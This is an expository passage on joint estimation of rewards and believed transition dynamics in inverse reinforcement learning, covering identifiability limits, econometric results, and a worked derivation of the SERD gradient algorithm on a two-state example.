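In the two-state example, one expected value was enough to determine b's transitions because there was only one unknown probability. One expected value is not enough when b has three or more possible next states. Suppose b can lead to states worth 0, 5 and 10, and the log odds imply an expected value of 5. Then b might always lead to the middle state, to the best and worst states half the time each, or to each of the three a third of the time. The demonstrator would choose b equally often in all three cases.

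The shortage of equations grows quickly with the number of states. In the earlier example with 10 states and 4 actions, the policy has 30 independent probabilities, while the transition model has 360. Rawat and Rust note that researchers commonly make up for this shortage by assuming a functional form with few parameters. If a single slip probability governs every move on a grid, for example, every choice on the grid is evidence about it. Rawat and Rust cite a study in which Anderson and colleagues infer what professional tennis players believe about how the direction of a serve affects the server's chance of winning the game. The reward is uncontroversial (1 for winning the game and 0 otherwise), and Anderson and colleagues also restrict the form of the beliefs.

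The learner can also look for situations in which the same transitions lead to states with different values. In the example above, suppose that the middle state is worth only 2 the following year, and that the demonstrator's choices now imply an expected value of 3.8. Write p for the probability of the middle state and q for that of the best one:

5p + 10q = 5

2p + 10q = 3.8

Subtracting gives 3p = 1.2, so p = 0.4 and q = 0.3, which leaves 0.3 for the worst state.

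An and colleagues turn this into a general method for decisions with a final period, such as a working life that ends in retirement. People's beliefs stay the same from year to year, but the values of the states change as the end approaches, so each year's choices add new equations. The reward function can be unknown except for one action's reward in each state, which serves as a reference point. With J states, the method needs J + 1 consecutive periods if the researcher already knows what people believe about one action in every state, and 2J periods if the researcher knows this for only one state. The researcher has to know some belief in advance because choices depend only on differences between beliefs. Without a final period, choice probabilities may not change over time, so An and colleagues instead use an additional state variable whose transitions they assume people know.

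Different tasks can serve the same purpose as different years, because each task attaches its own values to the states. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, take this idea furthest. Their agent is deterministic, so each choice yields only an inequality, but they can give it as many goals as they like. To find the probability that action b leads from one state to another, they have the agent bet on how often it will reach the target state if it tries b a fixed number of times. One first move commits it to at most k arrivals, and another commits it to more than k.

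The agent can't influence the outcome of b, so it does best by choosing the likelier side. When k is small it bets on more than k arrivals, and as k rises it eventually switches. If the true probability is 1/3 and the agent has 99 tries, the switch comes at about 33. Richens and colleagues prove that the error of an estimate based on this idea is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

where P is the true probability, n is the largest number of sub-goals in a goal that the agent can handle, and δ is the largest fraction by which its success rate falls short of the best possible. With P = 1/3, n = 100 and δ = 0.1, the bound is 0.07. They also tested a simplified version in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agent failed completely at some goals, which makes the guarantee empty, but the average error still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

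Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the result to agents that choose randomly, provided δ is below one half. Both methods need an agent that will respond to thousands of artificial goals, but a log of someone's daily deliveries or commutes contains only one or a handful.

The agent also has to look ahead. With γ = 0, the transition terms drop out of the log-odds identity and the choices contain no information about transitions. Similarly, Richens and colleagues prove that for agents that only pursue goals for the very next step, an optimal policy doesn't guarantee any useful bound on the transition probabilities.

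### From the demonstrator's beliefs to the world

The probability of 1/3 in the two-state example is what the demonstrator believes about b. If b really led to state 2 every time, a demonstrator who didn't know this would make the same choices, and the learner would still calculate 1/3. To draw a conclusion about the world, the learner needs an assumption about how well informed the demonstrator is.

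The strongest assumption is that believed and real transitions are equal, which economists call rational expectations. They mostly use it to infer people's beliefs from transitions estimated from recorded outcomes. Joint estimation also uses it to infer beliefs from choices and improve the estimate of the real transitions. Suppose the log of 100 choices in the two-state example had included the outcomes of the 34 tries of b. The standard error of the estimate of P(2|1,b) would be 0.09 from the choices alone, 0.08 from the outcomes alone, and 0.06 from both together.

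If the demonstrator is wrong about the dynamics, combining choices with recorded transitions biases the estimate. Suppose b leads to state 2 with probability 2/3, but the demonstrator believes the probability is 1/3. Fitting one shared model to the same amount of data gives an estimate of about 0.52, which matches neither the true probability nor the demonstrator's belief. Separate estimates from the choices and the transitions would differ by almost three standard errors, enough to suspect that the demonstrator is wrong. But if the log contains no outcomes of b, this comparison is impossible, and the learner's estimate of the true probability will be 1/3.

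*A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that fitting a model to choices tends to change the believed transitions so that demonstrated actions lead to more valuable states, and actions the learner's own policy would take lead to less valuable ones. If the same model is also used to estimate the real dynamics, that estimate becomes too optimistic about the actions an overconfident demonstrator prefers.

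The plausibility of equal beliefs depends on how the demonstrator learned. An and colleagues recount an argument by the economist Charles Manski that people can acquire correct beliefs by watching an earlier generation. This fails if conditions have changed since then or if people saw only part of what happened. When An and colleagues analysed household survey data, they found that women's beliefs about future household income differed systematically from what the records showed. Equal beliefs are a reasonable assumption for the owner of a carpet, who has probably crossed it hundreds of times, but less reasonable for someone who has avoided a road for ten years because of one bad traffic jam.

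An agent's record of success can also support the assumption. Richens and colleagues recover the real transitions because they assume that the agent succeeds in the real world. If they assume only that its behaviour is nearly optimal according to its own model, the same algorithm recovers that model instead, even if it is wrong. Even a successful agent can be badly mistaken about rare events, since the bound allows a large relative error when the true probability is small.

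The learner can still draw some conclusions about the world in Herman's intermediate cases, where the two models are only partly shared. If the learner knows that the demonstrator's beliefs are within 0.1 of the truth, an inferred belief of 1/3 puts the real probability between 0.23 and 0.43, before allowing for sampling error. The shared part can also be a single state. An and colleagues cite a survey in which people's survival expectations matched the actuarial tables at age 68 but not at other ages.

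*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) offers another kind of partial sharing. It assumes that a user knows which outcomes are possible but may be confused about which action produces them. The believed outcome of each action is then a mixture of the real outcomes of all available actions, and the learner only has to estimate the weights. This model exactly describes a user who has the left and right controls of a machine reversed, but it can't describe one who expects a movement that none of the controls can produce.

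Finally, the learner can let the two models differ freely, keeping evidence from choices separate from evidence from outcomes. This avoids the bias from a misinformed demonstrator, and if the reward is known, the learner can still infer what the demonstrator believes about b. But the real transitions of b stay unknown until someone tries it. For example, a robot whose owner may be mistaken about the carpet can infer the reason for the detour, but it has to drive onto the carpet to find out whether the detour is necessary.

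## When wants and beliefs cannot be separated

In the two-state process, the learner could infer where action b leads because the reward was given. In joint estimation, the reward is also unknown, so the same choices fit many combinations of reward and belief.

### The two-state process with an unknown reward

As before, action a leads from state 1 to the permanent state 2 with probability 2/3, the demonstrator chooses it 66.41% of the time, γ is 0.9, and the log contains no outcomes of b. The learner now knows only that the reward depends on the state and not on the action. Adding the same amount to both states' rewards doesn't affect behaviour, so a single number c can describe them, with a reward of −c in state 1 and +c in state 2. If c is negative, the demonstrator prefers state 1.

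The calculation runs as it did with a known reward:

V(2) = c + 0.9 × V(2), so V(2) = 10c

Q(1,a) = −c + 0.9 × (2/3 × 10c + 1/3 × V(1)) = 5c + 0.3 × V(1)

log 0.6641 = −0.409 = 5c − 0.7 × V(1), so V(1) = (5c + 0.409)/0.7

V(2) − V(1) = (2c − 0.409)/0.7

The log odds of a over b, 0.682, equal 0.9 × (2/3 − P(2|1,b)) times this difference. Rearranging gives

(2/3 − P(2|1,b)) × (2c − 0.409) = 0.530

This is one equation with two unknowns. If c = 1, then P(2|1,b) = 0.33, the earlier answer. The demonstrator wants to reach state 2 and prefers a because b is less likely to get it there. If c = −1, then P(2|1,b) = 0.89, and the demonstrator prefers a because it wants to stay in state 1 and b is more likely to move it out.

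The identified set contains far more than these two pairs. Since P(2|1,b) has to lie between 0 and 1, the equation excludes only values of c between about −0.59 and 0.60, for which the two states are too close in value to explain a 66% share. Any c outside this range fits if b is similar enough to a. With c = 10, for example, b has to lead to state 2 with probability 0.64. Every value of P(2|1,b) except 2/3 fits exactly one c. So the choices show that the demonstrator cares which state it is in and that b differs from a, but not which state it prefers.

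If the reward may also depend on the action, even this much cannot be inferred. The demonstrator may dislike b by 0.68, while a and b lead to state 2 equally often and c takes any value.

Some predictions don't depend on which explanation is right. If someone offers the demonstrator a one-time bonus of 1 for choosing action a, the log odds rise from 0.68 to 1.68, and every pair in the identified set predicts that the demonstrator will choose a with probability 84%. But the predictions differ if someone alters a so that it always leads to state 2 and the demonstrator knows this. The demonstrator with c = 1 then chooses a 73% of the time, and the one with c = −1 only 43%. Rawat and Rust cite work by Kalouptsidi and colleagues, among others, showing that important classes of predictions about changed conditions hold even when the reward and the beliefs remain uncertain.

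### Two explanations in simulation

Herman simulated this process with a demonstrator that always chooses a, so b never occurs. Herman generated 5,000 sets of demonstrations, each three steps long, and used them to compare joint estimation with a method that fixes the transition model first. The fixed model used a uniform guess for b, P(2|1,b) = 0.5. Joint estimation started from the same guess but could change it. Both methods started from a random reward weight between −10 and 10. Because a soft policy can match a demonstrator that never varies only if the rewards are infinite, Herman added a very small penalty on large parameters.

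The fixed-model method always returned the same explanation, a preference for state 2, because its guess of 0.5 is below 2/3, where only a positive c explains the preference for a. Given a guess above 2/3, it would always have returned the opposite explanation. Joint estimation found both explanations across runs, but each run returns only one, so an analyst has to repeat the estimation from different starting points to detect the ambiguity.

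Herman then compared how well the two explanations predicted the demonstrator's true behaviour. The preference for state 1 had the lower log-likelihood, and Herman suggests that this might indicate which explanation is more likely. But the gap was small, with all the plotted medians between −3 and −2.8, and it probably comes from the penalty. The two actions' probabilities of leading to state 2 differ by 2/3 if b never leads there, but by only 1/3 if b always does, so a demonstrator that wants to stay in state 1 needs rewards about twice as large to choose a as consistently. Without a limit on the rewards, both explanations can predict the choice of a with a probability arbitrarily close to 1.

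In an informal survey by Herman, most people assumed that the demonstrator wanted to reach state 2, but the demonstrations don't favor this over the alternative. People may have expected that someone who keeps choosing an action wants to go where it usually leads. That is often a sensible guess, but it is based on how demonstrators behave in general.

### Counting the unknowns

The same ambiguity arises in larger problems. If the learner lowers an action's reward and raises the discounted value of the outcomes the agent expects from it by the same amount, the action's soft value doesn't change. This is why the driver's log fitted either a dislike of the motorway or a belief that it gave a lower chance of arriving on time. The only limit is that an expected value must lie within the range of the values of the possible next states.

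A policy for |S| states and |A| actions contains |S|(|A| − 1) independent probabilities. The reward has |S||A| numbers, and the transition model has |S||A|(|S| − 1). On a 20-by-20 grid with five actions, the learner therefore gets 1,600 probabilities from behaviour but must estimate 2,000 rewards and 798,000 transition probabilities. Rawat and Rust count the discount factor as one more unknown. Longer logs make the estimates of the 1,600 probabilities more precise but don't add new ones.

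### Why simplicity doesn't settle the matter

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that choosing the simplest explanation that fits the behaviour is not a reliable way to infer preferences. They describe a demonstrator by a reward and a planner, which is a rule that turns any reward into a policy. The planner includes any false beliefs, biases and mistakes the demonstrator has. They also assume that the learner knows the policy and the environment perfectly, so more data would not change their result.

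If the planner can be any rule, every reward fits every policy, because one possible planner ignores the reward and always produces the observed behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann then construct three explanations that nobody would take seriously:

- The demonstrator wants nothing, and its planner produces the observed behaviour regardless.
- It gets a reward of 1 for whatever it does and 0 for anything else, and its planner always takes the largest immediate reward.
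- It gets −1 for whatever it does and 0 for anything else, and its planner always takes the smallest immediate reward.

They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Adding one short step, which applies the planner to the reward, turns a program for any explanation that fits into a program for the policy. Another short program turns the policy into any of the three absurd explanations, so no explanation can be much simpler than these three. If a sensible planner and reward fit, so does the same reward with its sign reversed, combined with a planner that reverses the sign back before planning. This takes only a few more characters of code, so a preference for simplicity can't distinguish what someone wants from its opposite.

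The argument depends on the programming language, since one could invent a language in which the sensible explanation has a one-character name. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a language in which the basic operations are short, which seems fair. They also conjecture that the sensible explanation is much more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify the size of every human bias (for example, how much more irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate than for wine). The sign reversal makes simplicity unreliable even if this conjecture is false.

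Joint estimation assumes much more about the planner, namely that the demonstrator follows a soft policy and can be wrong only about the transitions. This excludes some of the absurd explanations, such as a demonstrator that wants nothing, which would mean c = 0 and is ruled out by the choices in the two-state process. However, it doesn't exclude something close to the reversed reward, because c = −1 fits as well as c = 1. Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't settle it either, since neither a belief of 0.33 nor one of 0.89 is obviously simpler.

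Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or how rational they are, which observation alone can't supply. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested whether weak assumptions of this kind are enough. Their motivating case is a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. The student may have underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. People choose the first explanation without hesitation.

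Shah and colleagues assumed that a demonstrator plans in the same way on similar tasks and is close to optimal. They modeled the planner as a neural network whose layers mimic the repeated updates of value iteration, and trained it to imitate an optimal planner. They then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit the demonstrations. The demonstrators were simulated agents on 14-by-14 grids, including some that overestimated or underestimated the chance that their moves would succeed. The researchers scored an inferred reward by planning with it and measuring how much of the maximum true reward the plan collected.

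Averaged over all demonstrators, the method reached 86.4%. Without the initial training on optimal behaviour it reached 2.6%. Yet the version without initial training was better at predicting what demonstrators would do on new grids: for the overconfident ones it predicted 73% of actions correctly, against 64% for the version with it. An analyst who chose between the two by their predictions would have picked the one with the useless rewards. (Learning the planner first from tasks with known rewards gave 89.5%.)

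The benefit of learning the planner was less clear. For overconfident demonstrators that always took the action they thought best, an exact planner that assumed correct beliefs reached 97.5%, while the learned one reached 86.7%. The neural network's approximation errors hurt performance more than the wrong assumption did. But when overconfident demonstrators also chose noisily, the exact planner fell to 8.7%, while the learned one still reached 86.3%.

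These experiments support the view that assuming near-optimal behaviour can exclude reversed rewards, at least when the assumption is roughly true, as it was for these demonstrators. But Shah and colleagues gave the learner the real transition model. In the two-state process, the learner doesn't know where b leads, so the assumption doesn't help. A demonstrator that wants state 1 and one that wants state 2 can both be planning perfectly with correct beliefs.

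A demonstrator's false beliefs can even make its reward easier to infer, if the learner knows about those beliefs. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational demonstrator moves away from a hole whatever the nearby rewards are, so the learner can't infer those rewards from its choice. An optimistic demonstrator takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which shows the learner which one is larger.

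### What econometricians have established

Economists reached similar conclusions about dynamic discrete choice models. Choices alone don't determine the reward, the beliefs and the discount factor, a result that Rawat and Rust trace to several papers, including Rust (1994) and Magnac and Thesmar (2002). Kang explains that Magnac and Thesmar also showed that the reward is determined up to potential shaping once the transitions and the discount factor are known. On the 20-by-20 grid, that leaves 400 free numbers.

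To fix these numbers, economists assume the reward of one action, called the anchor action, in each state. In Rust's study of bus maintenance, the anchor is replacing the engine, whose cost is part of the model. Kang describes the assumption as a normalisation that doesn't restrict which preferences the model can represent. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous", because a wrong anchor gives wrong rewards and possibly wrong predictions even though the model fits perfectly. Both points are correct. No data from the original environment can contradict the assumed reward, so an analyst needs another reason to believe it before using the estimated rewards to predict behaviour under new transitions.

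Most of this work assumes that people's beliefs are correct. The method of An and colleagues avoids this assumption by using how choices change from year to year. The log odds of a choice in any year are the difference in immediate rewards plus a term that depends on expectations. If preferences don't change, subtracting one year's log odds from the next year's removes the rewards and leaves equations for the beliefs. The learner can solve these, then put the beliefs back into the original equations to calculate the rewards. If the data include the final period, the learner can find the differences in reward first, because the last decision doesn't depend on expectations.

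The same idea can resolve the ambiguity in the two-state process. Suppose the process ends after a final decision. At that point a and b have the same reward and no consequences, so the demonstrator chooses each half the time. State 2 is then worth c, and state 1 is worth −c + 0.693, where 0.693 (log 2) is the entropy bonus for an even choice. One decision earlier, the log odds of a are

0.9 × (2/3 − P(2|1,b)) × (2c − 0.693)

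At this step, the demonstrator chooses action a 59.7% of the time if c = 1 and P(2|1,b) = 0.33, and 63.0% of the time if c = −1 and P(2|1,b) = 0.89. A learner who knows that the demonstrator chooses a 66.4% of the time long before the end and 59.7% of the time just before the last decision has two equations in c and P(2|1,b). Their only solution is c = 1 and P(2|1,b) = 1/3.

This is weak evidence in practice, because separating 59.7% from 63.0% by two standard errors takes nearly 900 observations of that one decision. The answer also comes entirely from the entropy bonus. Without the constants 0.409 and 0.693, the two equations would determine only the product of c and (2/3 − P(2|1,b)), and infinitely many pairs would fit. If the demonstrator's randomness doesn't follow the assumed form, the learner may choose the wrong pair with high confidence.

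An and colleagues make similar assumptions. The researcher must know some of the beliefs, one action's utility, the discount factor, and the distribution of the random shocks. Beliefs must stay constant, so people can't be learning. The choice probabilities must also vary enough from period to period for the equations to have a single solution. The researcher can check this last condition in the data.

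Their simulations show that wrongly assuming people's beliefs are correct biases the estimated preferences, and a larger sample doesn't remove the bias. In their household survey data on women's decisions about paid work, women in low-income households were too optimistic that their income would rise. The model predicts that with correct beliefs, women with low and medium household incomes would be more likely to work and those with high incomes less likely. If the model had been estimated under the assumption of correct beliefs, these differences would have appeared as differences in preferences. The reverse error is also possible, because if preferences changed during the period, the change could appear in the estimates as a false belief.

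### Assumptions that shrink the identified set

The table shows how different assumptions change the count on the 20-by-20 grid, where the five actions are moving in one of four directions or staying put. Behaviour provides 1,600 numbers in every row. The counts ignore the edges of the grid.

| Assumptions | Unknown rewards | Unknown transition probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | 798,000 |
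| Every action leads to the same cell or one of its four neighbours | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| The same, and all cells of one terrain work alike (two terrains) | 2,000 | 40 |
| The same, and the reward is a weighted sum of two features | 2 | 40 |
| Beliefs are correct, and the log covers every action | 2,000 | 0 |
| The same, and the learner knows one action's reward in each cell | 1,600 | 0 |

Limiting each move to neighbouring cells removes the most unknowns, and sharing transitions across places then cuts the remaining 8,000 to 40. Sharing also improves coverage, because an action that the demonstrator avoids in one cell may be its best choice in another. A demonstrator heading east rarely moves west, but if it has to go west around a wall, those steps show how moving west works on all cells of that terrain. But the learner has to decide which places are alike, and the robot made this decision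 wrongly with the carpet.

With features as well, there are 42 unknowns and 1,600 observed numbers, but the observed numbers may not determine the unknowns because some may be redundant. For example, a building with a thousand identical copies of the two-state process supplies a thousand choice probabilities and has only two unknowns, c and P(2|1,b). All thousand probabilities give the same equation, so the ambiguity remains. An and colleagues' conditions on the variation in choices are meant to rule out this kind of repetition.

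If beliefs are correct, the learner can estimate them from recorded transitions and use the choices to estimate other things. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025), for example, takes people's expectations from the observed transitions and uses their choices to study utility and how strongly people favour the present. In the two-state process, 34 recorded outcomes of b would include about 11 arrivals in state 2 if c = 1 and about 30 if c = −1, so the two are easy to tell apart. Observing 11 arrivals would put c at 1 with a standard error of about 0.2, not counting the error in the observed choices. But assuming correct beliefs helps only if the data cover the relevant actions. In Herman's simulation, b never occurs, so the assumption doesn't exclude either explanation. Even with a known transition model, *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement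 Learning* (2026) shows that the reward is determined only up to shaping and arbitrary changes on state-action pairs that the demonstrator never visits.

A reward that depends only on the state excludes explanations in which the demonstrator dislikes an action itself. If the transitions are known, it usually removes the shaping ambiguity too. According to Kang, it does so exactly when no function Φ, other than a constant, changes the reward by the same amount for every action in a state. In the two-state process, this condition holds unless a and b are equally likely to lead to state 2. Assuming that reward depends only on the state is reasonable for a robot that only has to reach a couch, but not for a driver who pays a toll on only one of two roads.

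Knowing one action's reward in each state helps less when the transitions are unknown. Suppose the learner knows that a has a reward of −1 in state 1 and that state 2 has a reward of +1. This fixes both soft values, at 7.73 and 10. But b may have its own reward, and the equation for its soft value becomes

R(1,b) = −0.32 − 2.05 × P(2|1,b)

The reward of b can therefore be anything from −2.36, if b always leads to state 2, to −0.32, if it never does. The anchor makes this range finite, but it doesn't show whether the agent dislikes b or believes that b doesn't lead to state 2.

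Observing several tasks helps only if each one adds more equations than unknowns. Demonstrations under a second transition model can resolve the shaping ambiguity, as *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also notes, but if the learner doesn't know the models, each one adds as many as 798,000 unknowns. A new task in the same environment adds no unknown transition probabilities if the demonstrator's beliefs stay the same, but it adds 2,000 unknown rewards and only 1,600 choice probabilities, which worsens the shortage of equations. If two features describe each task's reward, a new task adds only two unknowns, and if the reward is known, it adds none.

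## Computing the joint gradient step by step

The two-state process has few enough unknowns to solve its equations by hand, but on a map with hundreds of states the learner has to search for the parameters. SERD, the method of Herman and colleagues, does this by gradient ascent. It starts with a guess for every parameter and computes the gradient, which lists how the likelihood of the demonstrations would change with each one. It then moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that raises the likelihood. Computing the gradient takes some work because a single transition probability affects the value of every state from which the demonstrator might go on to make that transition, and so affects choices all over the map.

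### Which parameters enter which term

The log-likelihood is the sum over choices and transitions introduced earlier:

L = Σ log π(a|s) + Σ log P(s'|s,a)

The reward weights, the parameters of the believed transitions, and any parameter of the choice rule, such as a noise level, appear only in the first sum. The parameters of the real transitions appear only in the second.

If the believed and real transitions have separate parameters, the learner can maximise each sum separately, unless a prior links them. If they share parameters, the learner adds the gradients of the two sums.

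Transition probabilities must stay between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, which an ordinary gradient step doesn't guarantee. Herman therefore gives each possible outcome of an action an unrestricted number, its energy, and makes the outcome's probability proportional to the exponential of that number. The slope of the second sum with respect to an energy is then the number of times the outcome occurred in the log minus the number the model predicts for the same tries.

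This slope is zero when the model matches the recorded frequencies, so if the learner starts from those frequencies, the first step depends only on the choices. Once the estimate has moved away, the second sum pulls it back with a strength proportional to the number of recorded tries. The estimate for an action with a thousand recorded outcomes will barely move, while the estimate for one with two or three can move a long way if that makes the observed choices more likely.

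### The slope of a choice

Write ∂ for the derivative with respect to one parameter, whichever it is. The soft policy satisfies log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s), and V(s) is the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, whose derivative is an average of the ∂Q weighted by the policy. Therefore

∂ log π(a|s) = ∂Q(s,a) − Σ π(a'|s) ∂Q(s,a')

A change in a parameter makes a logged choice more likely if it raises the soft value of that action by more than the average for the actions in that state. A change that raises the soft values of all the actions in a state equally has no effect on the likelihood of the choice.

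That leaves ∂Q. Differentiating the soft Bellman equation gives three parts:

∂Q(s,a) = ∂R(s,a) + γ Σ ∂P(s'|s,a) V(s') + γ Σ P(s'|s,a) Σ π(a'|s') ∂Q(s',a')

For a reward weight, the first part is the corresponding feature, f(s,a), and the second part is zero. The third part passes on the slopes of the demonstrator's possible next actions. Adding these up over all future steps gives the discounted amount of the feature that the demonstrator would collect after taking a. *Fast Rates* proves the matching result for tasks with a fixed number of steps, which is that the derivative of the soft value in the direction of a reward change is the ordinary value of that change under the current policy, without the entropy bonus. The resulting change in the policy has no first-order effect on the soft value because the policy already maximises reward plus entropy.

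For a transition parameter, the first part is zero and the second does the work. If the parameter is the energy of an outcome s', the second part equals

γ × P(s'|s,a) × (V(s') − average V after a)

Making a next state more likely raises the action's soft value if that state's value is above the average for the action's next states, and lowers the soft value if it is below. If all the possible next states have the same value, the slope is zero and the choices carry no information about where the action leads.

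The third part treats this quantity exactly like a reward. Suppose one set of energies describes driving on carpet anywhere in a house. The second part is non-zero only on carpet, but the third part carries it back to every place from which the robot might reach carpet. A choice made in the hallway, ten steps from the carpet, can therefore change the estimate of what happens on it.

### Solving for the Q-gradient

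The quantity ∂Q appears on both sides of its own equation. This is easier to deal with than it looks, provided that the learner has already computed Q, V and the policy for the current parameters. The first two parts are then fixed numbers, and the third is a weighted average of the unknown slopes. Writing x for the list of slopes, one per state-action pair, and b for the sum of the first two parts gives

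x = b + γMx

where the entry of M linking (s,a) to (s',a') is P(s'|s,a) π(a'|s'). This is an ordinary system of linear equations. The matrix M is the same for every parameter, and only b differs.

The learner can solve the system directly or start from any guess for x and apply the right-hand side repeatedly. If two guesses differ by at most d in any entry, they differ by at most γd after one round, because b cancels and each new difference is γ times an average of the old ones (each row of M adds up to one). Since γ < 1, repeated rounds shrink the largest difference toward zero, so there is only one solution and every starting guess converges to it.

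Kang also gives a short proof for the soft values. If two guesses for Q differ by at most d, the resulting values of V also differ by at most d, because the log of a sum of exponentials can't change by more than the largest change in its inputs. Averaging over next states can't increase the difference, and discounting multiplies it by γ.

All this assumes that Q has a derivative in the first place. Herman and colleagues establish this with the implicit function theorem, which applies if the transition probabilities are themselves differentiable in their parameters and the matrix γM − I is invertible. It is invertible because the rows of γM add up to γ, which is below one. The solution is

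x = (I − γM)⁻¹ b = b + γMb + γ²M²b + …

The formula printed in the paper's supplement, and again in Herman's thesis, lacks a minus sign. It inverts γM − I instead of I − γM, so a program that followed it literally would give every Q-gradient the wrong sign and move away from the answer. The iterative version of the equation is correct.

According to the SERD paper, a direct solution takes operations proportional to (|S||A|)³ for each parameter, and one iteration of the iterative method takes (|S||A|)². On a 20-by-20 grid with five actions, these come to 8 billion and 4 million, so the iterative method takes fewer operations if it needs fewer than about 2,000 iterations. Shrinking the error by a factor of 1,000 takes at most 66 iterations with γ = 0.9 and 688 with γ = 0.99.

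A careful program needs far fewer operations than either figure. Since M doesn't depend on the parameter, the program can decompose the matrix once and reuse the result for every parameter. Averaging the slopes over actions leaves one unknown per state, 400 instead of 2,000, so the direct solution takes about 125 times fewer operations. If each action can lead only to the same cell or its four neighbours, most entries of M are zero, and skipping them reduces a round to about 50,000 operations.

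### The algorithm

The complete method is a loop:

1. Estimate the transitions from the recorded counts, with some smoothing, and choose starting values for the reward weights.
2. Apply the soft Bellman equations repeatedly until Q and V settle.
3. Compute the policy from Q and V.
4. Apply the Q-gradient equation repeatedly until the slopes settle.
5. Add up the slopes of log π and log P over all logged steps, plus the slope of the prior if there is one.
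6. Move every parameter by its slope times a step size, and return to step 2 until the parameters stop changing.

Two-stage estimation stops using the recorded transitions after step 1 and updates only the reward weights in step 6. SERD goes on adjusting both.

Economists have long used the same arrangement, in which an inner loop solves the decision problem and an outer loop updates the parameters. Rust introduced it in 1987 as the nested fixed-point algorithm. Its main drawback is that the inner loop must run again after every update. Herman and colleagues reduce the computation by starting each Q-gradient calculation from the previous result, which is usually close to the new one because the parameters have changed only a little.

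### One step on the two-state process

This example reuses the two-state process with a known reward of −1 for each step in state 1 and +1 for each step in state 2, and γ = 0.9. Action a leads to state 2 with probability 2/3. The demonstrator chooses a 66.4% of the time, and the log contains no outcomes of b. The learner estimates p = P(2|1,b), starting from 0.5; the true value is 1/3. The step below changes p directly rather than through energies to keep the arithmetic short.

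The soft Bellman equations for the starting guess give

V(2) = 10 and V(1) = 7.93

Q(1,a) = 7.38 and Q(1,b) = 7.07

The model therefore predicts a with probability exp(7.38 − 7.93), or 57.7%. This is too low, which suggests that b is less useful to the demonstrator than the learner assumed.

For the gradient, let g be the slope of V(1) with respect to p. The slope of V(2) is zero, because nobody leaves state 2. Raising p shifts probability from state 1 to state 2, so the second part of the Q-gradient for b is 0.9 × (10 − 7.93) = 1.86. For a it is zero. Adding the third part gives

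∂Q(1,a) = 0.9 × 1/3 × g = 0.3g

∂Q(1,b) = 1.86 + 0.9 × 1/2 × g = 1.86 + 0.45g

Since g is the average of the two under the policy,

g = 0.577 × 0.3g + 0.423 × (1.86 + 0.45g), so g = 1.24

Iterating from zero converges to the same number, with successive rounds giving 0.79, 1.08, 1.18 and 1.22. The errors shrink faster than the guaranteed factor of 0.9 per round because the demonstrator soon ends up in state 2, which adds nothing more.

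The slopes are then 0.37 for Q(1,a) and 2.42 for Q(1,b). Subtracting the average of 1.24 gives −0.87 for the log-probability of a and 1.18 for that of b. Weighting these by the observed shares gives the slope of the log-likelihood per choice:

0.664 × (−0.87) + 0.336 × 1.18 = −0.18

The slope is negative, so the learner should lower p. A step of size 0.5 moves it from 0.50 to 0.41.

Solving the soft Bellman equations again with the new value raises the predicted share of a to 62.3%, closer to the observed 66.4%. The next two steps bring p to 0.36 and then 0.35, and after five steps p is within 0.002 of 1/3.

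Changing p slightly and solving the problem again is a simple way to check such a calculation, and would catch the missing minus sign. Raising p from 0.50 to 0.51 lowers the predicted share of a from 57.7% to 57.2%. The slopes give the same result. The derivative of the share is 0.577 × (−0.87), or −0.50, so an increase of 0.01 in p lowers the share by half a percentage point.

The slope of −0.18 is an average per choice. The sum over a log of 100 choices is −18, and a step size of 0.5 would then make p negative. The learner has to divide the sum by the number of choices or use a smaller step size. Near the solution, a step size above about 1.6 would overshoot by more than the remaining distance, even with the average slope. This limit is 2 divided by 1.27, the curvature of the average log-likelihood at p = 1/3. The same curvature gives the standard error of the estimate, which for 100 choices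 is 1/√127, or 0.09, as before.

Suppose the log also records where b led each of the 34 times the demonstrator chose it, and that 11 of those ended in state 2. At p = 0.5, the slope of the transition sum is 11/0.5 − 23/0.5 = −24, and the choices contribute −18. If the demonstrator knows the real transitions, the total slope for p is −42. If the two models are separate, the slope is −18 for the believed probability and −24 for the real one, and neither affects the other. If the model is shared but the demonstrator is misinformed, the two slopes can have opposite signs, and the estimate is the value of p at which they cancel.

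If the reward is unknown too, the same pass through the algorithm produces a slope for the reward number c, where the reward is −c in state 1 and +c in state 2. At c = 1 and p = 0.5, this slope is only 0.04 per choice. A joint step of size 0.5 moves c from 1 to 1.02 and p from 0.50 to 0.41. Further steps lead to about c = 1.04 and p = 0.35. This pair predicts the observed share exactly, so the gradient is zero and the search stops. The true pair, c = 1 and p = 1/3, also predicts the share exactly. Both pairs lie on a curve of equally good answers, and the point where the search stops on that curve depends on where it started and how the learner scales the parameters.

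### Demonstrators who plan well but act noisily

The soft policy describes a demonstrator that accounts for its own future randomness when planning. Some people may be better described as choosing the best plan as if they will make no mistakes, then making some when they act. For example, a robot's owner with an unsteady hand on the joystick might know the best route but sometimes steer wrongly.

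The method for this case goes back to policy matching, which Neu and Szepesvári (2012), in *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods*, set out for known transitions (they had first presented the work in 2007). They compute ordinary optimal action values, in which the value of the next state is that of its best action:

Q*(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σ P(s'|s,a) max Q*(s',a')

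Each action's probability is then proportional to exp(βQ*(s,a)), where a larger β means the demonstrator makes fewer mistakes. The learner adjusts the reward to reduce the squared differences between predicted and observed action probabilities, with more weight on states that the demonstrator visits often.

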